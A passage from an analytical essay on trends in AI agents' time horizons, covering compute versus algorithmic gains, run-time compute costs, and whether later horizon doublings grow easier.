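Measured progress depends on which older model is the starting point. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, need half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. If developers keep scaling up these models without finding new methods, their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, but their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year.

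Whitfill and colleagues first subtract what larger training runs achieve with current methods, so their figure of 3.5 doesn't use a distant starting point in this way. But they assume the slope for Llama and Qwen applies back to GPT-2. If older methods had a lower slope, larger training runs contributed less to early growth than this assumption implies, and better methods contributed more.

The switch to Transformers can't explain the horizon trend, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Without that switch, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured or took from other research were worth only about a factor of 10 by 2023, while four years of progress at 3.5 times a year would give a factor of 150. Better data and post-training may fill the gap, because they affect horizons but aren't included in the factor of 10. The slope of 0.454 could also be too low, in which case larger training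 runs caused more of the growth and better methods caused less.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much algorithms' dependence on scale inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10 units of compute in 2025 and another with 30 units in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 100 units, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But with 10 units, the new methods match what the 2025 methods achieve with 25, so they are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

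The smaller figure applies when compute stays fixed, as it would in a software-only singularity. Davidson expects the correction to be small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. A comparison over ten years could be far more misleading.

Some methods help only in large training runs. This mostly supports the forecast that horizon growth will slow if compute growth slows, though through a different mechanism. A compute slowdown would leave developers with fewer experiments and also keep training runs too small for these methods to help. Gundlach and colleagues add that such methods are harder to discover because they may look unimpressive in a small experiment.

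### Cases that could separate the causes

Researchers need cases in which compute and methods grow at different rates, and laboratories with fewer chips provide some. METR has measured horizons for Chinese models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. A laboratory that uses the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the training compute should have a horizon about 35% as long. At the old pace of horizon growth, it would be 10 or 11 months behind.

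A much shorter lag would suggest that compute matters less than the slope implies, but other factors also affect the lag. A smaller laboratory can save compute by training on a stronger model's output, which would shorten its lag. Leading companies may also keep their best methods secret, as Fogelson and colleagues note, which would lengthen the lag.

OpenAI's own history may provide another test. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the company's figures for the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models on OpenAI's code after pretraining, the initial stage of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary cause, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research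 and spare compute at once.

If gw is right, horizons kept rising while pretraining compute barely grew. GPT-5's horizon was 59 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on METR's revised tasks, yet at the average rate, loss would have fallen by only about 0.04 over those 21 months. Pretraining compute could not have driven most of that growth, but total training compute could have, because it includes reinforcement learning.

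Progress also sped up at different times at different companies, which is not visible in an industry-wide trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If researchers knew how much compute each company used for each stage of training, they could check whether these speedups followed increases in compute or changes in method.

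A company could answer this more clearly with a controlled experiment. It would train models with its 2025 methods and its 2026 methods, each at the same two levels of compute, and measure the four models' time horizons on the same tasks. Comparing the two levels of compute for the same year's methods would show how much horizon rises with compute under those methods. Comparing the two years' methods at the same level of compute would show the gain from better methods, and a larger gain at the higher level would show that their benefit depends on scale. But the experiment would require training an expensive model with outdated methods at the higher level of compute, which a company has little commercial reason to do.

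## What compute spent at run time adds

More run-time compute can extend a model's time horizon after training ends by letting the model reason for longer before it acts, take more steps with its tools, or attempt the whole task several times. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but each task adds its own run-time compute cost.

Evaluators usually count run-time compute in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

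### One long run or several short ones

A long attempt gives an agent time to find and repair its mistakes. Several shorter attempts raise the chance that one of them succeeds, but this helps only if a person or a test can tell which one did. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models, compared the two approaches using the same amount of chip time. Across two models and six tasks, the long run did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. It did better every time on whole systems, but on the smallest pieces of software, the best of four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's performance.

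Returns to repeated attempts also diminish. Fogelson and colleagues cite a formula that often fits the results:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = e^(−a × k^(−b))

The constants a and b are positive. If a is 0.69 and b is 0.5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 50% with one attempt, 71% with four and 84% with sixteen. If the attempts were independent, four would give a 94% chance. The formula gives a lower figure because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks.

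### A published horizon is one point on a curve

METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord reports asking METR for its cost data and learning that it runs models until their performance stops improving, sometimes spending just enough to reach that point and sometimes many times more. A published horizon is therefore one point on a curve of horizon against budget, usually on the flat part, and we can't tell from METR's total spending on a model how little it would have cost to reach the same horizon.

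*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 80% horizons for narrow cybersecurity tasks at different token budgets. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 7 times the horizon for 20 times the tokens, an elasticity of 0.65. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about three times as many tokens.

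Extra tokens help much less with some other kinds of work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau can also come from the test itself, because limits on time or the number of turns can stop a model that could still make progress.

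Until recently, many models plateaued early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. In March 2026, AISI reported that frontier models since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks. A larger budget therefore lengthens the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, which makes progress look faster. For models from the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

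### Ord's argument about hourly cost

Ord asked whether longer horizons have become more expensive to reach. By his figures, over the seven years of the trend, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. More efficient methods and chips offset some of this growth, so the effect on cost isn't obvious.

Ord measures hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours the task takes a person. If horizons and the cost per task both triple each year, hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than horizons, AI becomes less competitive with human labor even as its horizon grows. Ord compares such a trend to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical.

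Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of horizon against spending per task. Each model's curve rises steeply at low budgets and then flattens. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. A 1% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1% below the sweet spot and by less than 1% above it. At what Ord calls the saturation point, a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

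| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | any task length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

The GPT-5 figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, and the $240 gives only a 50% chance of success. Spending 24 times as much lengthens the horizon 2.7-fold, an elasticity of about 0.31, which is half of what AISI measured.

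*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on 108 long tasks in everyday computer programs, also found that token costs rise steeply as agents approach their highest completion rates. But completion rates cannot exceed 100%, so they would level off somewhat even if horizons kept growing.

Ord also compared the models with each other, because diminishing returns for one model don't show that run-time spending drove the trend across models. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that part of the horizon trend comes from an increase in run-time compute that companies can't sustain. Spending per hour of work can grow quickly while it is far below a human wage, but companies have little commercial reason to spend more than that wage. If the pattern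 continued, practical uses of AI would fall further behind METR's chart.

According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord goes further in a related essay, arguing that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from spending much more compute each time a model is used.

The evidence on hourly cost has several weaknesses, and Ord listed most of them. The chart covers few models, and METR estimated the prices of the most expensive ones, GPT-5 and o3, from those of the older o1. Ord thought the true costs of GPT-5 and o3 might be several times lower than the estimates.

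### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that cost per task can rise for two reasons. An agent may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Greenblatt reserves the term inference scaling for the second, and only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

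The invented figures below separate the two, with human labor at $120 an hour.

| Model | Horizon | AI cost at the horizon | Human cost | AI cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| New model, larger tasks only | 4 hours | $24 | $480 | 5% |
| New model, more compute per hour | 4 hours | $240 | $480 | 50% |

Both new models have a four-hour horizon and cost more per task than the old one. At $24 per task, AI labor stays as cheap relative to human labor as it was before, so developers can repeat the gain as often as they can train better models. The $240 model achieved part of its gain by spending more per task, which used up most of AI's price advantage over human labor. Doubling its cost again as a share of the human cost would eliminate the rest.

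Greenblatt expects each model's horizon to rise in proportion to spending at first and then more slowly, with a proportional range that extends further for better models. For work that is easy to check, there may then be a long range where eight times the compute doubles the horizon, an elasticity of one third, which is close to the 0.31 for GPT-5. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending the proportional range, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the post were invented to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that this happened.

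Ord replied in the comments that the real curves start out even steeper than Greenblatt had drawn them, with some horizons seeming to grow as the fifth power of spending at low budgets. He added that the curves for several OpenAI models cross, so the newer model is cheaper at some horizons and more expensive at others. Even if each new model outperforms the last at every budget, hourly costs at the sweet spot can still rise.

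Greenblatt then raised a problem with the chart. METR ran the agents with a large budget and calculated what they would have scored if stopped earlier, rather than asking them to do their best on a small budget. An agent that leaves part of its work until the end looks much worse on this measure than it would if it had planned for a small budget. Ord accepted the point. It weakens any estimate of low-budget performance from these curves, including the elasticity of 0.31.

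### What successful runs actually cost

METR's public data also allow a more direct test, because they include the number of tokens used in most runs. A later analysis multiplied token counts by market prices and compared the cost of successful runs with the human cost of the same tasks. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, current frontier models cost about 3% as much as people, and this percentage had not risen as horizons grew. Capping AI spending at between 1/4 and 1/32 of human cost barely changed the trend since 2024, with horizons doubling every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap.

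The same data help explain why Ord's hourly costs were so high. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range on METR's chart takes a budget of more than $10 per task. This is because the fitted horizon depends partly on successes on much longer tasks, which need a large budget. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon inflates the hourly cost.

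These results favor Greenblatt's account of METR's tasks, but they probably make AI labor look too cheap. Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that need few tokens, and users also pay for failures. Including failed runs raised costs noticeably for o1 and o3, though not for most other models. The trend in relative cost is more reliable than the 3% figure.

AISI found a similar pattern in the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so longer tasks took no more tokens per human hour than short ones. AISI's own rounded examples imply a steeper increase, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. That is at least a 100,000-fold increase, while an exponent of 1 would give about 2,400-fold for a 40-hour week. If the steeper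 increase is right, long tasks cost more per human hour than short ones, as Ord feared.

If AI costs about 3% as much as human labor, companies could spend about 30 times more per task before losing the price advantage. With an elasticity of 0.31, that would make the time horizon nearly 3 times as long, and with AISI's 0.65, about 9 times. At a doubling time of 131 days, these gains equal 6 to 14 months of progress. Companies could make this gain only once, but the data suggest that most of it is still unused.

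### Falling prices for the same performance

The models Ord compared were all among the best available when they came out, so the comparison doesn't show how the cost of a given capability changes afterwards. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated in February that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. It falls because companies train smaller models to match older large ones, new chips do more calculation per dollar, and models learn to reason in fewer words.

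In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell less than the token count did, by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 in a year.

At such rates, an ability doesn't stay too expensive for long. If o3 did cost $350 per hour of human work on 1.5-hour tasks, and prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, AI could do the same tasks for the engineer's $120 within about six to eight months. An ability that starts at ten times the cost of human labor would take 12 to 17 months to match it. Practical use would keep falling further behind METR's chart only if the starting price, relative to human labor, rose with each new generation.

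At any one time, slightly weaker performance can also cost much less. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. The extra $73.40 per task bought only a small improvement, at least on this scale.

Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate stronger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. A model may also need to be above a certain size to be a good general agent, which would slow the fall in prices. Even a rapid fall in prices wouldn't let us work out how much of the horizon trend came from run-time compute. Lower prices make rising token use affordable for longer, but the added tokens may still have caused part of the gain.

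### Horizons without written reasoning

One way to separate gains in the model from gains in thinking time is to remove the thinking time. Researchers did this in 2026 with Think Fast, a suite of 37 benchmarks on which models must answer without writing out any reasoning. On 31 of them the answer is a single token, so the model has to solve the problem before it writes anything. The researchers compared success rates with the time people need and fitted a logistic curve, much as METR does.

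GPT-5.5's 50% horizon on the short-answer tasks was about 3 minutes (confidence interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes). OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra was too strong for the suite, scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Its fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, and the confidence interval had practically no upper limit. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes (interval 8 minutes to an hour). A critic objected that the assumed failures largely determined this result, and that Astra might well succeed on some tasks longer than two hours.

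If we accept the estimates of 3 and 19 minutes, the horizon without written reasoning doubled more than two and a half times between these models. The scores on individual benchmarks are firmer evidence of gains that longer thinking can't explain. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and Astra scored 55%.

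Epoch AI notes that this ability seems to be growing exponentially and that reinforcement learning doesn't appear to be the cause. If it depends on larger models, though, each token may take more compute, so removing the written reasoning doesn't fully remove run-time compute from the comparison. These results also can't show how much of METR's trend came from better models, because METR's tasks require many steps with tools and no agent could do them in a single answer.

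### How counting run-time compute changes the elasticity

Run-time compute used on a test isn't optimization power in Bostrom's sense, because it doesn't improve the model. It does lengthen the measured horizon, so a calculation of returns to training compute should subtract its contribution. Suppose that

H = K × C^ε × B^δ

where H is the horizon, K is a constant, C is training compute and B is run-time compute per task. The exponent ε is the historical elasticity with respect to training compute, which still includes the effect of better methods. The exponent δ is the elasticity with respect to run-time compute. In continuous growth rates,

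ε = (growth of H − δ × growth of B) ÷ growth of C

On the 131-day trend, H grows at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Training compute grows fivefold each year, which is a continuous rate of 1.61. Ignoring run-time compute, the elasticity of H with respect to training compute is 1.93 ÷ 1.61, or 1.20, so recalcitrance per hour of horizon appears to fall. If run-time compute per task doubles every year and δ is 0.65, run-time compute adds 0.65 × 0.69, or 0.45, to the growth rate of H. The elasticity is then (1.93 − 0.45) ÷ 1.61, or 0.92, and recalcitrance appears to rise.

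| Growth in run-time compute per task | Elasticity if δ is 0.31 | Elasticity if δ is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 times a year | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 5 times a year | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Ord's 100,000-fold increase in tokens over seven years averages about fivefold a year. At that rate, the apparent fall in recalcitrance since 2023 disappears for both values of δ. The figures are only illustrative, because token use may have grown at a different rate since 2023, and older models gained less from extra tokens than the recent ones AISI tested.

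Under Greenblatt's distinction, we might instead count only growth in AI cost as a share of human cost, because a person who works on a task for twice as long also costs twice as much. METR's run data suggest that this share has stayed roughly constant, so we would subtract nothing and the elasticity would remain 1.20.

The appropriate calculation depends on the buyer. A customer with a fixed budget for each task gains less from new models than METR's chart suggests, because longer tasks need more tokens, while a customer who pays in proportion to the human work replaced gets the full improvement. Recalcitrance rises in both cases on the logarithmic scale.

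### When run-time compute pays for research

Once AI systems do AI research, their run-time compute does become optimization power. We then need to know how much improvement a dollar spent on agents buys compared with a dollar spent on people. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people make the same progress on a problem. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

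METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress when METR retested their results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made some progress, but the expenditure horizons were only between $0 and $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved little.

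An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not achieve twice the gain if it is run twice. METR compares finding improvements to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the improvements, a second run finds few that the first one missed, while people can still reach the others. Returns to spending on agents therefore diminish faster than returns to spending on people. If that stops being true, agents could remain the better buy at every budget.

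## Whether later doublings are easier than earlier ones

A doubling time counts every doubling of the horizon as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from one month to two. If later doublings need less effort, horizons will grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Extending a straight line through past horizons on a log scale would then underestimate future ones.

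### From ability to horizon

Designers of exams use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian apply it to AI models and METR's tasks. With suitable units, the model is

log odds of success = ability − difficulty

Each additional unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by the same factor. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so its 50% horizon is roughly the length at which a typical task's difficulty equals the model's ability.

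How fast horizons grow therefore depends on how difficulty rises with task length. If every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons. If each doubling adds less than the last, the same steady gains produce superexponential growth. If the additions shrink fast enough, difficulty has a ceiling, and a model with ability above that ceiling would have no limit on its horizon.

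### The case for easier doublings

METR's shortest tasks mostly test knowledge. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. The shortest tasks that someone might pay for separately take about an hour. To get from the shortest tasks to hour-long ones, a model has to learn to use tools, find errors and plan, but a two-month project probably needs few skills that a one-month project doesn't.

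Lifland and Jurkovic used this argument in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They thought that, for people, one-month and two-month tasks differ less in difficulty than one-day and two-day tasks do. They were unsure whether this is also true of AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

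Suppose an AI system could do every task that human experts can, however long, with at least a 50% success rate. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, although its ability would be finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend in horizons must be faster than exponential.

But this is a demanding standard. People failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so a system that only equaled a typical baseliner would have a finite horizon. Even if the argument is right, horizons could grow exponentially for decades before growing any faster than that.

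A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman system doesn't need an infinite horizon, only one longer than a person could achieve in a lifetime. A working life of 40 years is about 80,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours. If each doubling took 131 days, reaching that horizon would take about four and a half years.

Recovery from mistakes could explain how a finite improvement removes the limit on an agent's horizon. In the earlier example of an agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps, raising the share it repairs from 90% to 99% lengthens its horizon from 693 steps to about 6,900. Raising the share to 100% would remove the limit entirely, so the last percentage point adds more than all the others together. That point may not be easy to gain, because each tenfold rise in horizon still requires a tenfold cut in unrepaired mistakes.

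### A worked series

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the probability that doublings get faster as part of their forecast of the first superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave 10% to growth in which doublings get slower, and the rest to exponential growth.

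Their starting point was an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the doubling time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years.

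| Doublings | Horizon, in human working time | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if doubling time is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 29 | 45 |
| 15 | 4 years | 36 | 68 |
| 20 | 131 years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43 | 135 |
| no limit | infinite | 45 | never |

The two columns stay close for the first few doublings and then separate. Under superexponential growth, the forecast also depends less on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, which is one of its least certain inputs. Lifland's central guess for this horizon was 10 years of work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 adds 31 months to the forecast under exponential growth but only about four months under superexponential growth.

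In May 2025, Lifland stopped assigning one fixed probability to superexponential growth and made it more likely to begin at longer horizons, where he thought the arguments for it were stronger. In the model that extends the horizon trend, only a quarter of the simulations then had superexponential growth from the start. This change delayed the median forecast date by five months.

### Less compute for each doubling

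In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling of the time horizon takes less calendar time than the last. The later AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), applies the same idea to effective compute, with a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. If growth in compute slows, the doublings take longer, even if each needs less compute than the last.

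Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 4.4 times as much effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate past doublings did. If every later doubling also takes 4.4 times as much, a 2.7-million-fold increase is enough for ten doublings. If the logarithm of this factor instead shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the second doubling takes 3.8 times as much and the third 3.3 times, and the same 2.7-million-fold increase is enough for infinitely many doublings.

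The parameter has a large effect on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, found that switching to an exponential trend with the other settings fixed moved the forecast date for full automation of coding from about 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the exponential forecast back to 2030. Forecasters who disagree about the trend's shape can reach similar dates if they also disagree about the current doubling time.

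Whether recalcitrance falls under superexponential growth depends on the scale. If we count both effort and horizon in doublings, recalcitrance falls throughout the worked series, provided effort grows steadily. If we count only horizons in doublings, as on the logarithmic scale, recalcitrance is proportional to the level of effort multiplied by the current doubling time. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effort rises faster than the doubling time falls until about seven months before the horizon becomes infinite, so recalcitrance on this scale would keep rising for most of the series.

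By the summer of 2026, the model's developers had stopped relying on horizons alone and were giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. They were unsure which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and disagreement about the curve led to very different predictions. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of evidence that AI was speeding up research. This is a different cause of acceleration from easier doublings.

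### What the curve fits can rule out

Kwa and colleagues preferred an exponential to a straight line and a hyperbola. It accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across 12 leading models. Of the three curves, only the hyperbola is superexponential. In its simplest form, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Rejecting that curve is little evidence against doublings that shorten by 10%. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, whose doublings can shorten more gradually, but decided that fitting more parameters to 12 models would probably produce worse predictions. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data could greatly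 change the predicted ceiling.

A gentle bend in the trend is hard to detect. For example, two different curves can pass through the horizons of both GPT-2 and o3. One has a constant doubling time of 193 days. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling time falls from 318 days to 103 between the two models.

| Date and model | Constant doubling time | Doublings 10% shorter each time | METR's estimate |
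|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019, GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 5.4 minutes, or 3.5 on revised tasks |
| April 2025, o3 | 110 minutes | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4 hours | about 24 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| December 2026 | 16 hours | about 10 months of work | |

GPT-4's original estimate is closer to the exponential curve, but its revised estimate is about midway between the two curves, as is the estimate for Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes both curves' predictions. A single change to a faster exponential in 2024 could produce the same result.

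The predictions differ by a factor of about 100 by December 2026, but the difference becomes obvious above 16 hours, where measurements from the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable. Estimates below 16 hours are also imprecise. According to METR, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks was 2.3 times its estimated horizon, which is more than one doubling.

Moss reached a similar conclusion with a fuller statistical model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Four shapes of growth, including one that levels off, fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. For reaching a horizon of 125 years, the linear trend, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033. A quadratic trend, which bends upward, gave July 2028 to March 2032.

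### GPT-5 and later evidence

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. This seemed to count against the AI 2027 forecast. A critic pointed out that a superexponential curve published with the forecast reached four hours by the end of 2025. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was simplified, and that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the central superexponential path of the actual forecasting model.

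The critic was right about the pace. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the newer tasks. If its 80% horizon was about a fifth as long, as was typical, it was roughly one hour. The AI Futures Model's developers acknowledged that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than they had predicted, and attributed 0.6 years of the delay in their new forecast to this. But even if growth started more slowly than AI 2027 assumed, later doublings could still take less time than earlier ones.

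Greenblatt responded to GPT-5 with a slower forecast, in which the 80% horizon would double every 170 days and reach one month in about four years. If the first doubling took 170 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach one month in 2.8 years. The two cases differ mostly in the later doublings, so a single model released near the start would give little evidence about which is right.

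The doubling time of 50% horizons had fallen since 2024, which fit the superexponential view better. Kokotajlo nevertheless leaned against that reading in December 2025, because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, and nobody expects those to grow superexponentially. A common cause, such as more reinforcement learning, would explain both changes. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the faster growth was the start of a steep rise.

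Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes the strongest claim that superexponential growth has already begun. The claim is about software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. An agent can write a set of tests for such a task, then spend a very long time using them to improve its program. A bad decision rarely ruins the result, because later tests reveal the problem.

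Redwood Research tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks was between one month and several years, at a cost similar to human labor. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while the author had expected about 4 times. In each of two large software projects, agents appeared to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work. The author had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going.

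These results show that horizons can become very long where recovery is easy, but they don't show how horizons grow over time. If a type of task were always 20 times easier, every model's horizon would rise by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Redwood Research had evidence that recent progress was faster than expected, but no series of measured horizons from successive models. It also thought the 90% horizon was much shorter, closer to hours or days than months. If agents could reliably recover from any mistake, the 90% horizon should become very long too.

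### Why long tasks may be harder

Most long projects may lack easy ways to check the work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often struggled to tell whether their solution was correct when they had no tests to run. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each piece of information was hard to obtain. If a person would learn only after three months that a design was wrong, an agent may not be able to find out any sooner.

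In RE-Bench, participants can use a program to score their work. Lifland and Jurkovic report that AI agents used it about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times. Some of the agents' success came from making small changes and checking the score, which is much less useful when feedback takes weeks.

The forecasters disagreed about how much this matters. They estimated how long AI would take to progress from coding projects with clear instructions and tests to projects with only a vague description. Lifland's median estimate was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3 months, and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a median of 18 months. Lifland expected skills from long, well-specified projects to carry over to vaguer ones, but worried that AI would keep improving at checkable work mainly by trying many things.

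Training data could be another obstacle. The FutureSearch forecasters warned that developers might need synthetic (computer-generated) data, and that producing it for very complex projects could be a huge challenge. In reinforcement learning, a month-long attempt gives a developer only one final result, while the same computing resources could supply results from thousands of short attempts. Redwood Research expects that it generally won't be practical to train agents on tasks that use as many resources as real work.

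Training on shorter tasks might be enough for longer ones if the skills generalize. A model that learns to plan, test and correct itself on a day-long task could do the same on a month-long one. Redwood Research found that judgment was improving more slowly than other agent skills, and that good judgment in one field didn't carry over well to others. Later doublings should get easier if long tasks depend mainly on persistence, but they may get harder if long tasks depend on judgment.

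### A bend between 2 and 30 minutes

In an October 2026 analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian looked for changes in difficulty within the existing data. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, that can flatten or steepen but never fall.

The second of the two versions also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and accounts for a model getting similar results when it repeats a task. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

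To check that the curves weren't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using only the other four. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible curves and the straight line gave nearly the same answers.

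In the fitted curve, task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length than a model with a 4-minute horizon.

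The invented figures below show how a trend line can mislead someone who uses it to infer effort. In this example, ability grows by two units a year, and each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and one unit outside that range.

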